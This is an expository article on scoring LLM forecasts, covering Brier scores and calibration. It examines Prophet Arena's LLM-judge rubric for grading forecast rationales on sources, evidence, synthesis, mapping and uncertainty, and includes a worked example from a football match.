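# Grading the reasoning behind LLM forecasts with an LLM judge and a rubric

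## Why forecasts are graded on their reasoning as well as their outcome

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast events much as a person does. It reads about a question, gives a probability, and usually writes a short explanation, or rationale. Anyone can score the probability once the outcome is known, but the rationale has to be graded differently. Researchers now often have a second language model grade it against a written list of criteria.

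*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) grades forecasts on both their reasoning and their outcome. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes its questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events.

### What a forecast contains

An event on Prophet Arena might be "Who will win the 2025-26 NBA Championship?" Each event has one or more yes-or-no markets, such as whether the Boston Celtics will win. A Yes contract pays a dollar if they do, so a price of 80 cents implies that traders put the chance at about 80%. Yang and colleagues treat these implied probabilities as a set of forecasts, called the market baseline, and compare every model with it.

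Before the event resolves, a search model collects recent news about it. Prophet Arena combines the news with the latest prices into a prediction context, which it gives to every forecasting model. Since none of the forecasting models did the searching, differences between them should come from how they reason. Each model returns a probability for every market in the event, along with a short rationale.

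Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, write the basic step as

$$(q, \mathcal{E}) \rightarrow p$$

where q is the question, 𝓔 the evidence and p the probability. The rationale does not appear in this formula, and it usually does not enter the score either. Prophet Arena logs every rationale but computes its main rankings from the probabilities alone.

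### Scoring the probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. For an event with m markets it is

$$BS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_j - o_j)^2$$

where p is the probability for market j and o is 1 if the market resolved to Yes and 0 if it resolved to No. A model's overall score is the average across events. Lower is better. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, use as the mark of an uninformed forecast. (ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares language models with human forecasters.)

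The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is p\*, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

$$(p - p^*)^2 + p^*(1 - p^*)$$

The second term is the event's own randomness, which no forecaster can reduce. The first term is zero only when p equals p\*, so on average nobody gains by shading a forecast up or down. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper.

Calibration is a separate matter. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort forecasts into bins by probability and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

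$$ECE = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\bar{o}_k - \bar{p}_k\right|$$

Here n is the number of forecasts, n_k the number in bin k, p̄ the average probability stated in that bin, and ō the share of events in that bin that happened. Lower values are again better.

A forecaster can have a good ECE and a poor Brier score. Suppose half the events in a set happen. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time has a perfect ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster says 0.9 for every event that happens and 0.1 for every event that does not. She has a worse ECE of 0.1 but a better Brier score of 0.01, and most people would prefer her forecasts.

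Yang and colleagues used these measures to score 2025 models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market baseline and 0.219 for Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the five models they highlight. GPT-5 was clearly better calibrated than the market, with an ECE of 0.042 against 0.069. The Brier scores are so close that it takes many events to tell the forecasters apart.

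### Why one outcome says so little

Yang and colleagues give an example with two forecasters. The true chance of some event is 0.6. Alice says 0.6, which is exactly right. Bob says 1. If we only count correct calls, the two are tied, since both expect the event and both are right 60% of the time. The Brier score does separate them, but only on average:

| | Alice says 0.6 | Bob says 1 |
|---|---|---|
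| Event happens (60% of the time) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Event does not happen (40%) | 0.36 | 1 |
| Expected score | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Alice has a much better expected score than Bob, but Bob scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Someone who judged them on a single event would therefore pick the wrong forecaster more often than not.

Scoring more events makes it easier to tell who forecasts better. Bob's error is so large that over ten independent events of this kind, he finishes ahead of Alice only about 5% of the time. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. If Carol says 0.7 each time, her expected score is 0.25, just 0.01 worse than Alice's. Over ten events she beats Alice 38% of the time, and it takes roughly 260 events before Alice has a 95% chance of being ahead.

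Those 260 events have to be independent, and real forecasting questions often are not. The 1,367 events in Prophet Arena contain 72,136 markets, an average of more than 50 per event. A single championship settles the markets on every team, so the number of markets is much larger than the number of independent tests of the model.

Recent contests between the best LLM and human forecasters have been close. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with long records of unusual accuracy, though Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human baseline dates from 2024. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by just 0.26 points per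 question, a margin that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, could not distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Market prices remain hard to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reported that by 11 August 2026, 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the market price they received, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests.

### What a look at the reasoning might add

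Forecasts are also graded on their reasoning because outcomes are slow to arrive as well as noisy, while a rationale can be read on the day of the forecast. ForecastBench includes questions that resolve from a week to ten years after the forecast. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* that even on short questions, a track record takes weeks or months to build.

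A further reason, which Yang and colleagues stress, is that two models can give similar probabilities based on very different reasoning. For example, two models might both give the Celtics a 30% chance, one after working through injuries, the schedule and past seasons, and the other by copying the market price from its prediction context. Their Brier scores would be identical. The copied forecast may well be a good one, since Yang and colleagues found, on a sample of 100 events, that models given only market prices did only slightly worse on average than models given both prices and news. But the second model has shown no ability to forecast without a price, and a reader can't tell this from its score.

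Finally, reading the reasoning may show what to fix. Alur and colleagues ran their forecasting system several times on each question and asked a language model to read the separate forecasts and merge them into one. The scores showed that the merged forecasts were substantially less accurate than a simple average. To find out why, the team read the reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards its answer (which may differ from the rationale it presents). They found that the merging model gave too much weight to outlying opinions, so they now have it look for points on which the forecasts disagree and run new searches to settle them.

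In the same report, Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving perhaps 0.6 to an event whose true chance is 0.85. The traces include justifications such as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe." But a calibration check would have exposed the hedging without anyone reading the traces, and the remedy was a statistical correction that pushes probabilities away from 0.5. Reading the reasoning was useful for the merging problem, but it mostly just illustrated the hedging.

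### The case for accuracy alone

Many people who work on forecasting would say that the reasoning behind a forecast matters little, and that forecasters should be judged on their accuracy over many questions. This is a serious position, because a fluent explanation can make a bad forecast look good but can't improve a strictly proper score. The noise in single outcomes is a reason to ask more questions, not necessarily to grade explanations. ForecastBench takes a similar approach. It collects written rationales from its human forecasters and publishes them as data, but it ranks people and models on the accuracy of their probabilities.

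Karvetski and colleagues followed 990 forecasters from one season of a tournament to the next and found that earlier accuracy was the best predictor of later accuracy, with a correlation of 0.70. It was a better predictor than how often people updated, how large their updates were, or a score based on their written reasoning. Some of that stability may reflect diligence, since the accuracy measure also gave credit for answering more questions. Still, the result makes it hard to prefer a grade for reasoning to a good track record.

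Forecasters often lack a track record. A new model has none, and a system must wait 50 days after submission to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard. By the time a language model has built up a long record, its developer may well have replaced it. Someone who must act on a single forecast about the next decade cannot wait for the score. In such cases the rationale may be most of the available evidence, so it matters whether a grade for the rationale helps predict accuracy. If it doesn't, those who defend grading on accuracy alone are right about ranking, and the grade could at best help developers find faults.

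### How people graded rationales before language models

People were grading written reasoning long before LLMs existed. Traditionally, trained experts did this by hand coding, which means reading each text and scoring it for a feature such as how well the writer weighs competing points of view. This is slow, so few projects could do it for more than a small collection of texts.

Software made it possible to score any number of rationales, but only crudely. One widely used program, LIWC, counts words in categories such as emotional tone and references to the past or future. Another, AutoIC, estimates the complexity of an argument partly from connecting words. It treats "however" as a sign that the writer is contrasting two views, and "in addition" as a sign that the writer is adding support for the same view. But a forecaster can write "however" without weighing anything, or compare two views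 carefully without using any of the expected words.

One large effort to have people judge forecasting rationales came out of the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which a US intelligence research agency, IARPA, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers forecast geopolitical events and could explain their reasoning in writing. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered 424,764 rationales on 498 questions. It trained its forecasters with a checklist called CHAMPS KNOW:

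- **C**omparison classes: how often have similar things happened before?
- **H**unt for the right information.
- **A**djust the forecast as the evidence changes.
- Use **m**athematical and statistical models.
- Hold **p**ost-mortems on forecasting errors.
- Be **s**elective about which questions get time and effort.
- Identify the **k**ey players and their incentives.
- Understand **n**orms and protocols.
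- Bring in **o**ther perspectives.
- Consider **w**ildcards, meaning unlikely events that would change the picture.

In the last season, forecasters on a parallel platform rated the usefulness of selected rationales from 1 (no use of CHAMPS KNOW) to 5 (great integration of it). The raters had already forecast the same questions, and they saw each rationale without its probability. They produced 105,780 ratings of 9,831 rationales.

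This was already grading with a rubric, but it combined ten pieces of advice into a single rating. A rationale rated 2 might have ignored base rates, overlooked the key players, or been only three lines long, and the rating does not show which. Some of the advice is also hard to assess from a short text, since a forecaster may hold excellent post-mortems and never mention them.

### Handing the job to a language model

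An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Yang and colleagues took the method from earlier work on evaluating chatbots. The prompt contains the text to grade and a rubric, which lists the dimensions to grade and describes what earns each score. These descriptions are called anchors. Without them, one judge may give a 3 to text that another would give a 4.

Grading reasoning with a language model is appealing partly because it is inexpensive. Karvetski and colleagues paid about $400, less than a cent per rationale, to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, check 55,463 rationales from the ACE tournament for sixty patterns of reasoning. Coding that many by hand would have been impractical. Unlike a word counter, a language model can also recognise a base rate when the writer never uses the term.

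The other attraction is detail. The ACE raters gave one number, while Yang and colleagues' judge gives five scores, each from 1 to 5. The scores cover the choice of sources, the evidence taken from them, how the rationale combines that evidence, how well the reasoning matches the stated probability, and the treatment of uncertainty.

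## Grading the choice of sources and the evidence taken from them

Two of the five scores concern a forecaster's material. One covers the sources a rationale relies on, and the other covers the evidence it takes from them. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, give both scores using these anchors, shortened here:

| Score | Sources | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every fact tied to a direct, authoritative source, with sources weighed by reliability | Every critical piece of evidence, correctly ranked, with insight well beyond the surface |
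| 4 | Exactly one minor flaw, such as a secondary source where a primary one was available | One important element missing, or importance slightly misjudged |
| 3 | Several significant weaknesses, such as two or three weak sources treated as authoritative | Reasonable evidence, with noticeable gaps or shallow treatment |
| 2 | Most claims unsourced, heavy reliance on weak sources, or no sign of knowing that sources differ in quality | Mostly headline facts, with significant omissions |
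| 1 | No meaningful citations, only unreliable sources, or fabricated references | Nothing that helps to predict the outcome |

The source anchors also rank types of source, starting with official data, such as figures from the US Federal Reserve, Treasury or Bureau of Labor Statistics. News from reputable outlets ranks next, followed by the market data in the prediction context. Articles rank far below market data, and blogs far below articles. The anchors do not define the difference between an article and news.

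The source score combines at least three things: how good the sources are, how carefully the rationale cites them, and whether they visibly shaped the forecast. A model that relies on excellent sources but cites them sloppily could get the same score of 3 as one that cites poor sources neatly.

Yang and colleagues seem to have written the ranking with economic forecasts in mind, but 76% of the events in their full dataset were sports events. The reasoning scores come from a random sample of 100 events, which probably has a similar mix. Central-bank data doesn't help predict a basketball game. A judge might reasonably treat a club's injury announcement as an official statement, which the anchors count as highly reliable, but it has to infer this.

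### A fixed reading list

Yang and colleagues call the source dimension "source selection", but the search model, GPT-4o, had already selected the sources. It was told to find exactly ten recent, relevant sources for each event and summarise each in three sentences. The score therefore reflects how well a model uses the sources it was given.

The source list also limits the score a model can earn. The search instructions specify that sources should be recent and relevant, but not that they should be official or primary. For a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, the ten sources were betting pages, sports outlets, a general newspaper and Reuters, with no statement from either club. On a strict reading of the anchors, no model could have earned a 5 for that match.

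The forecasting models also worked from a different ranking. Each source in the prediction context has a rank, and the models are instructed to give more weight to sources with smaller rank numbers. If a blog has rank 1 and a Reuters report has rank 8, a judge that follows the rubric will take marks off a model that follows its instructions.

Giving every model the same list is a good way to isolate reasoning, but it limits how much models can differ on source scores. Yang and colleagues graded eleven model configurations, all from 2024 or 2025. Average scores ranged from 2.97 to 3.71 for sources and from 2.29 to 4.14 for combining evidence. They suggest this pattern may reflect a ceiling effect, in which further gains depend mainly on better reasoning once models are proficient at retrieval and at extracting evidence.

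This conclusion does not follow, because the models retrieved nothing, so we can't tell from their scores whether better retrieval would help.

The scores were also well short of the maximum. The stronger models averaged about 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5 for sources, between "adequate" and "good" on the rubric's labels. The ten summaries may have held all of the models back, in which case a better list would raise the scores and improving retrieval would be worthwhile after all.

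Alur and colleagues tested this more directly by changing how their forecaster searched. Without search, its Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.123. They then gave the model the results of three queries it had written, a fixed procedure much like the one in earlier forecasting systems. With the weaker of two search providers, this barely helped (0.122). The best score, 0.114, came from combining the better provider with agentic search, in which the model decides what to look up and can follow up on what it finds. They argue that search may be the most important part of forecasting, and that Prophet Arena makes the task much easier by fixing the sources.

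### News against market prices

The rubric ranks reputable news above market data. Yet in Yang and colleagues' own comparison, models given market prices alone did almost as well as models given both prices and news, while models given neither did worst. The main benefit of adding news was more consistent forecast quality. News also seemed to help more in politics than in sports or entertainment.

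This is hard to reconcile with ranking news first, at least for a dataset made up mostly of sports. The anchors rank sources by reliability, and the price is fairly reliable. A benchmark for reasoning could reasonably give more credit to a model that works from the news than to one that copies the price, but that would be a reason other than reliability.

Alur and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the 76 ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets:

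| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with no search and no price | 0.116 |
| Model with the price but no search | 0.103 |
| The price alone, with no model | 0.096 |
| Model with agentic search but no price | 0.085 |
| Model with agentic search and the price | 0.075 |

Here the model did better with good search than with the market price, which fits the rubric's order. But on a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy markets, the price beat Alur and colleagues' full system, scoring 0.111 to its 0.126 (lower is better). The weight each source deserves seems to depend on how good the search is and how closely traders are watching the question, which a fixed ranking cannot capture.

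### Noticing what a rationale leaves out

To score evidence, the judge has to identify what is missing, because a score of 5 allows no meaningful omissions and a 4 allows exactly one. It can do this only if it has seen the source material or already has knowledge of the subject.

In the summaries for the Real Madrid match, for example, Reuters reported that Kylian Mbappé was doubtful with a high fever, which might leave the team without a recognised centre forward. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rationale mentions only "minor lineup challenges" for Real Madrid. This plays down an important fact, but a reader would need to see the summaries to notice.

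Such things are unlikely to be in the judge's training data, because Anthropic released the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025, a month before the match, and the events in the dataset run until October. The judge prompt that Yang and colleagues published contains the anchors but does not show whether the judge also receives the ten summaries. If the judge receives them, it can check a rationale against them, but it cannot detect what the search missed or what the summaries left out. Otherwise, the evidence score mostly measures how thorough the rationale looks.

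A related problem is that the top anchor rewards going well beyond surface facts. A model given only three-sentence summaries can do this by drawing careful inferences from them, adding details from memory, or making details up. A judge without the sources would struggle to tell these apart, and models' memory is unreliable. When Yang and colleagues asked models to recall past events, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was wrong.

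### When added sources make things worse

Yang and colleagues also tested search on 100 Kalshi events that closed before October 2023. The outcomes were public by the time of the test and predated every model's training cutoff, so a competent search should find the right answer, or at least improve on the answer a model gives from its training alone.

Adding sources generally made models' answers more accurate for widely covered events, such as large moves in stock indices. But for the events that models recalled worst from memory, it often made their answers even less accurate, although these events had the most room for improvement.

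Yang and colleagues think this probably happened because the sources contained several similar numbers and dates. For a question about President Biden's approval rating on 30 August 2023, for example, a search may return ratings for other days and from other polls, and the model has to pick the right one. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that models have not yet mastered retrieval.

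The other example is a pair of questions about the price of Bitcoin at 9 a.m., one for 4 July 2025 and one for 9 July. Adding sources improved the forecasts for one date and made them worse for the other, but the appendix is inconsistent about which. According to the main discussion, the sources made the forecasts worse for 4 July and better for 9 July. The text accompanying the chart of Brier scores gives the opposite result, and the chart's caption doesn't make clear which is correct.

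The lesson that Yang and colleagues draw depends on whether the sources actually helped on 4 July. They describe that day's list as a jumble of forecasting bots, a ChatGPT-based prediction and mainstream news, and the 9 July list as more coherent, with specialist cryptocurrency sites converging on about $115,000 to $125,000. If the 4 July sources did help, the messier list led to the better forecasts.

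The lists themselves do not show such a clear contrast. The 4 July list does include some poor material. One page describes Bitcoin as testing $70,000, while another puts the price at $107,024 two days before the event. But the predictions on the 9 July list hardly converge, ranging from $86,300 to about $150,800. That list also includes an article titled as a prediction for 12 July that reports Bitcoin already at $118,000, so it may have been published after the event being forecast. The case covers only two events and doesn't clearly point either way, so it is weak evidence about source quality.

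### Sourcing in human rationales

There is more evidence on how human forecasters use sources. Karvetski and colleagues call their sixty patterns of reasoning Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), and several of them concern sourcing. GPT-4o scored each pattern in each rationale as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2).

The EQM closest to the rubric's source dimension is "Source Credibility and Reliability", which applies when a forecaster presents information from a source and assesses how far to trust it. GPT-4o found this in fewer than 1% of the rationales, so Karvetski and colleagues dropped it under a rule they had set in advance. Their study therefore cannot show whether forecasters who assess their sources in writing are more accurate. Such assessments were rare partly because half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer, which left little room for them. Longer rationales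 from language models might contain more, but this would need to be checked.

Other sourcing patterns were common enough to analyse. Karvetski and colleagues predicted that even taking a source at face value would be associated with accuracy, since using outside information should be better than unsupported assertion. In a regression that included the fifty remaining patterns and the length of the rationale, the coefficient for this pattern was slightly negative, while the coefficient for news that is easy to find was slightly positive. News that takes advanced searching to find made no difference for single forecasts, and its coefficient was slightly negative for forecasters over a season. These coefficients are all small and reported without margins of error, so I would not read much into their signs.

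The clearer result is that "Fact Based" rationales were associated with greater accuracy, both for single forecasts and for forecasters over a whole season. A rationale counts as "Fact Based" if most of it consists of statements with verifiable details, such as measurable data, historical events or cited reports. Rationales that were mostly vague generalities were associated with lower accuracy.

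That is some support for grading evidence, but it has limits. When Karvetski and colleagues fitted a model that keeps only the patterns that improve its predictions, it dropped "Fact Based". Other patterns apparently carried the same information. GPT-4o also saw the question, the forecast and the rationale, but not the sources. It could recognise a statement that someone could check, but it could not check it. (Human raters reward factual detail too, and by more than its link with accuracy justifies.)

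### Grading an agent that searches for itself

Alur and colleagues' forecaster chooses its own queries and decides when to stop searching. To grade its use of sources, a judge needs both the rationale and a log of what the forecaster searched for, what the searches returned and what it did next.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces a rubric called SEIPH for this. It splits an agent's work into segments, and a judge grades each segment using only the information available at that point. This guards against hindsight, since a search that looks careless after the event may have been reasonable at the time. The judge reads the question, the visible searches and reasoning, and the agent's belief state, its running record of evidence and probabilities.

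Two of SEIPH's five dimensions cover the same ground as Prophet Arena's source and evidence scores:

- **Search:** whether the queries look for information that matters to the forecast, cover what is still unresolved, and stop once more searching would add little.
- **Evidence:** whether the sources are reliable and relevant to the event, and how the agent treats unverified or repeated reports. Five stories that all repeat one Reuters report should not count as five pieces of evidence.

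The remaining dimensions cover inference, probability and the upkeep of the belief state. Each dimension has three criteria, which the judge scores 0, 1 or 2. The score for a dimension is

$$z = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + x_3}{6}$$

so an agent that gets 2, 1 and 1 for search scores about 0.67. The description of the evidence dimension contains no fixed ranking of official data, news and blogs. A judge can treat an injury report as strong evidence about a match without having to stretch the rubric.

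A judge may need more than the raw log, because logs are long and hard to follow. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned the logs of five search agents into graphs that trace evidence from the query that found it to the final answer. Failures visible in these graphs were more closely associated with wrong answers than were the verdicts of an LLM judge that read the raw log or the list of queries. The agents were answering questions rather than forecasting, but forecasting logs present much the same difficulty.

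A grader also needs to distinguish poor searches from misread results. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025), a model labels each set of search results as sufficient or insufficient, and as clear or unclear. If an agent goes wrong after getting sufficient, clear results, it probably misread them.

*RAP* (2026) makes this separation by calculation. Its agents assess how much attention researchers are giving a topic and forecast how that will change. For the assessment, one can calculate the answer implied by the papers still visible to the agent at the end of its search. If this differs from the answer in the full collection of papers, the agent gathered an unrepresentative sample. If it differs from the agent's own answer, the agent misinterpreted the papers it had. The agents made both kinds of error. Most forecasting questions do not allow such a calculation,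 but the distinction is still useful.

Grading also requires checking whether the rationale reports its sources accurately. A cited page may not exist, or it may exist but not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats these as separate problems. It also cites an earlier evaluation of research agents, in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research, launched in February 2025, to 94% for Claude with search.

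*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a strict check for the second kind of failure. An LLM judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in a cited claim with the page that the agent retrieved. The claim scores 1 if the page supports it, and 0 if the page contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. This would catch a forecaster that cites a real page about Biden's approval rating but takes the figure for the wrong day. The prompts in *DEER* (2025) go further in some respects by having an LLM identify factual claims that have no citation, distinguish claims that a source contradicts from claims it merely fails to support, and judge whether each web address is trustworthy.

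Some checks are much looser. In *AstaBench* (2025), if only the title of a reference is available, the judge accepts the citation if the title suggests that the paper is relevant. That may be tolerable for scientific papers, but it would be a poor rule for forecasting. In the Bitcoin lists, for example, many pages have almost the same title but predictions that differ by tens of thousands of dollars.

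Prophet Arena would need the check at two points, because its forecasters see only summaries. Comparing the rationale with the summary would reveal the forecaster's mistakes, and comparing the summary with the full page would reveal the searcher's. A complete audit would also assess whether the page is reliable. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026), no benchmark yet covers every step from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

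Forecasting also requires checking the dates of sources. When researchers test an agent on questions that have already resolved, a page from after the forecast date can reveal the answer. Alur and colleagues used an LLM judge to look for such leaks in their search results, then reviewed 502 of its verdicts by hand. The judge had flagged 81 results, of which only 16 were real leaks. Of the results it passed, 98% were clean, and they conclude that the results it passes are fairly safe to trust. But the judge missed 9 of the 25 leaks, and leaks were so rare that a judge that flagged nothing would have been right 95% of the time.

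## Grading how evidence is combined and turned into a probability

A forecaster with good evidence still has to decide how much each piece matters and settle on a number. Prophet Arena's rubric grades this in two parts. The synthesis score covers how a rationale combines and weights its evidence, and the mapping score covers how well the stated probabilities follow from that reasoning. Yang and colleagues also call the mapping dimension "reasoning-to-prediction alignment". The anchors, shortened here, are:

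| Score | Synthesis | Mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Step-by-step reasoning with "explicit numerical weights", each firmly justified | Every probability "mathematically derivable" from the evidence and weights |
| 4 | Mostly explicit reasoning, but weights somewhat implicit or not quite fully justified | Most probabilities well justified, with one or two slightly under-explained |
| 3 | Basic logic for combining evidence, with implied weights or logical gaps | Some probabilities clearly derived, others somewhat arbitrary |
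| 2 | Mostly a list of evidence, with no clear way of integrating it | Probabilities largely disconnected from the evidence |
| 1 | A pure list of facts | Arbitrary numbers with no connection to the analysis |

The 2024 and 2025 models that Yang and colleagues graded differed more on synthesis and mapping than on the other three dimensions. Average mapping scores ranged from 2.14 for Llama 4 Maverick to 3.97 for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, which also had the best synthesis score. Yang and colleagues believe that these two dimensions drive the differences in accuracy between models, but that interpretation depends on what the scores measure.

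### Good weighting and visible weighting

In the judge's prompt, the heading for synthesis includes "Reasoning Transparency", and the heading for mapping includes "Traceability". These labels fit the anchors well, because a forecaster must show its weights and how they lead to the final number to earn a 5. The judge is supposed to check that each weight has a solid justification, but the anchors include no criteria for whether a weight is correct.

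The synthesis anchors do not mention overlapping evidence. Suppose a forecaster correctly calculates a weighted average and shows every step, giving the market price a weight of 50%, three expert previews 40% and an injury report 10%. If the experts took their views from the betting odds, the forecaster has counted much of the same information twice. Another forecaster who points out that the previews repeat the odds and stays close to the market price has weighted the evidence better, but without numbers would probably earn a 3 or a 4.

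The scores for GPT-5, a model from 2025, suggest that visible working matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues graded it at three reasoning settings:

| GPT-5 setting | Sources | Evidence | Synthesis | Mapping | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3.69 | 3.64 | 3.26 | 3.58 | 3.90 |
| Medium | 3.69 | 3.65 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 3.94 |
| High | 3.69 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.94 |

More reasoning raised the synthesis score by almost a full point without changing the scores for sources and evidence. Yet Yang and colleagues found that the GPT-5 variants made fairly similar predictions. By contrast, Meta's 2025 models Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout had similar synthesis scores (2.43 and 2.29), but the average distance between their predictions was the second largest of any pair. These are averages, and the predictions may come from different runs than the graded reasoning. Still, it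 seems that a model can improve its synthesis score a lot without changing its forecasts much.

Numbers are still useful, because a phrase such as "significantly outweighed" is compatible with a forecast of 75% or 95%. If a forecaster says instead that a striker's absence cuts his team's odds by a tenth, a reader can dispute that step, and can reverse it if the striker recovers. Numbers also make it easier to spot double counting and arithmetic errors.

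Researchers can check without a judge whether a set of probabilities is consistent. If exactly one outcome can happen, the probabilities should sum to 1. A forecaster also shouldn't give Bitcoin a higher chance of finishing the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. Yang and colleagues scored models from 2024 and 2025 on both kinds of consistency, where 1 is perfect. Every model scored above 0.99 on the first and between 0.90 and 0.999 on the second. Most models do well on both checks, but a forecaster can pass them with probabilities that have nothing to do with the evidence.

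The main argument against demanding numbers is that forecasters often have no sound basis for a precise weight. Nobody knows exactly how much a new manager's unfamiliar tactics change a team's chances. A forecaster who must give a figure may make one up, which looks more rigorous than writing "somewhat" but is less honest. The requirement also penalises forecasters who weigh evidence well but cannot explain how they do it.

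Evidence from human forecasters doesn't settle this. Karvetski and colleagues had planned to test "Fermi Breakdown", in which a forecaster splits a question into parts, solves each one and combines the answers. Of their sixty patterns, this is probably the closest to what the top anchors describe, but they dropped it because it appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. "Statistical Reasoning", which covers base rates and simple models, appeared in 19%. It was associated with greater accuracy, but it added almost nothing to predictions that already used the other patterns.

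Two further patterns cover forecasters who state a baseline probability and then adjust it up or down. Forecasters who adjusted upward more often were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.15). Karvetski and colleagues had expected the opposite, since earlier research had linked upward adjustments to optimism. The result may be because stating a baseline is a good habit whichever way one adjusts it. However, the models that keep only the patterns that improve their predictions kept neither of these, so this is weak support for stating a baseline and the adjustment to it.

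### One match, two forecasts

The match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal on 18 June 2025 shows how the anchors apply to real rationales. GPT-4o, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, received the same ten source summaries and the same market prices. The prices were about 74 cents for a Real Madrid win, 15 for a draw and 14 for an Al Hilal win. They add up to 103, so to turn them into probabilities we divide each by 103:

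| Outcome | Market | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Madrid win | 71.8% | 70% | 79% |
| Draw | 14.6% | 20% | 13% |
| Al Hilal win | 13.6% | 10% | 8% |

Odds make it possible to see how strongly each model must have weighted the rest of its evidence. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the market's odds on a Real Madrid win were 0.718/0.282, or about 2.55. Bayes' rule for updating on new evidence is then

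$$\text{new odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{old odds}$$

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if Real Madrid win, divided by how probable it is if they don't. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference. GPT-4o's 70% corresponds to odds of 2.33, and Gemini's 79% to odds of 3.76, so

$$LR_{\text{GPT-4o}} = \frac{2.33}{2.55} \approx 0.91 \qquad LR_{\text{Gemini}} = \frac{3.76}{2.55} \approx 1.47$$

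If the market price is the starting point, GPT-4o's forecast implies that the other evidence counted slightly against Real Madrid. Gemini's forecast implies that the same evidence counted moderately in their favor, and was about one and a half times as probable if they were going to win as if they were not. Neither rationale includes these or any other weights.

Gemini's figure is hard to justify from its rationale. The rationale cites expert analysis, betting odds and market data, which all favour Real Madrid, and an injury to Al Hilal's top scorer, Aleksandar Mitrović. But the experts, bookmakers and traders were largely drawing on the same information, and newspapers had already reported the injury. The rationale includes no reason to think that traders had underrated Real Madrid, which would be needed to justify going from 72% to 79%.

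GPT-4o stays closer to the market on a Real Madrid win, and its rationale gives a reason for its main change, which is a higher probability of a draw. Real Madrid's uncertain defence and the possible absence of Kylian Mbappé "slightly raise the probability of a tie". This only partly fits the numbers. GPT-4o puts the draw 5.4 percentage points above the market, taking 3.6 points from Al Hilal's chances and only 1.8 from Real Madrid's, yet problems at Real Madrid should have helped Al Hilal too. Mitrović's absence could explain the difference, but the rationale mentions it without linking it to Al Hilal's lower probability.

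By the rubric's anchors, both rationales deserve about a 3 for synthesis, since each has a basic logic but doesn't state its weights. For mapping, a strict grader might give GPT-4o a 3 and Gemini a 2. These grades are a little unfair because Prophet Arena's default prompt asks for a rationale of just three sentences, whereas Yang and colleagues graded reasoning elicited with a more demanding prompt.

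Either model could have earned higher grades by adding numbers. GPT-4o might have written that Mbappé's illness multiplies Real Madrid's odds by 0.90, the new tactics by 0.95 and Mitrović's absence by 1.07. Applied to the market's odds, these factors give 70%. Gemini might have used 0.95, 1.20 and 1.30 for the same three facts, which gives 79%. Both forecasts would then be mathematically derivable. But I chose these factors to reach the probabilities the models had already given, and anyone can do the same for any probability between 0 and 1. A careful judge might question the justification for each factor, but it couldn't tell from the arithmetic whether the factors were chosen before or after the forecast.

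The match ended in a 1–1 draw. With three markets, the Brier scores are

$$BS_{\text{GPT-4o}} = \frac{0.70^2 + (0.20-1)^2 + 0.10^2}{3} = 0.380$$

$$BS_{\text{Gemini}} = \frac{0.79^2 + (0.13-1)^2 + 0.08^2}{3} \approx 0.462$$

The normalised market prices scored 0.422, so GPT-4o beat the market and Gemini did worse. However, Al Hilal's goalkeeper saved a Real Madrid penalty in stoppage time. If it had gone in and Real Madrid had held on to win, Gemini would have scored 0.022, the market 0.040 and GPT-4o 0.047. The order would have reversed, even though the quality of the two rationales would have been the same.

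### What human forecasts suggest about alignment

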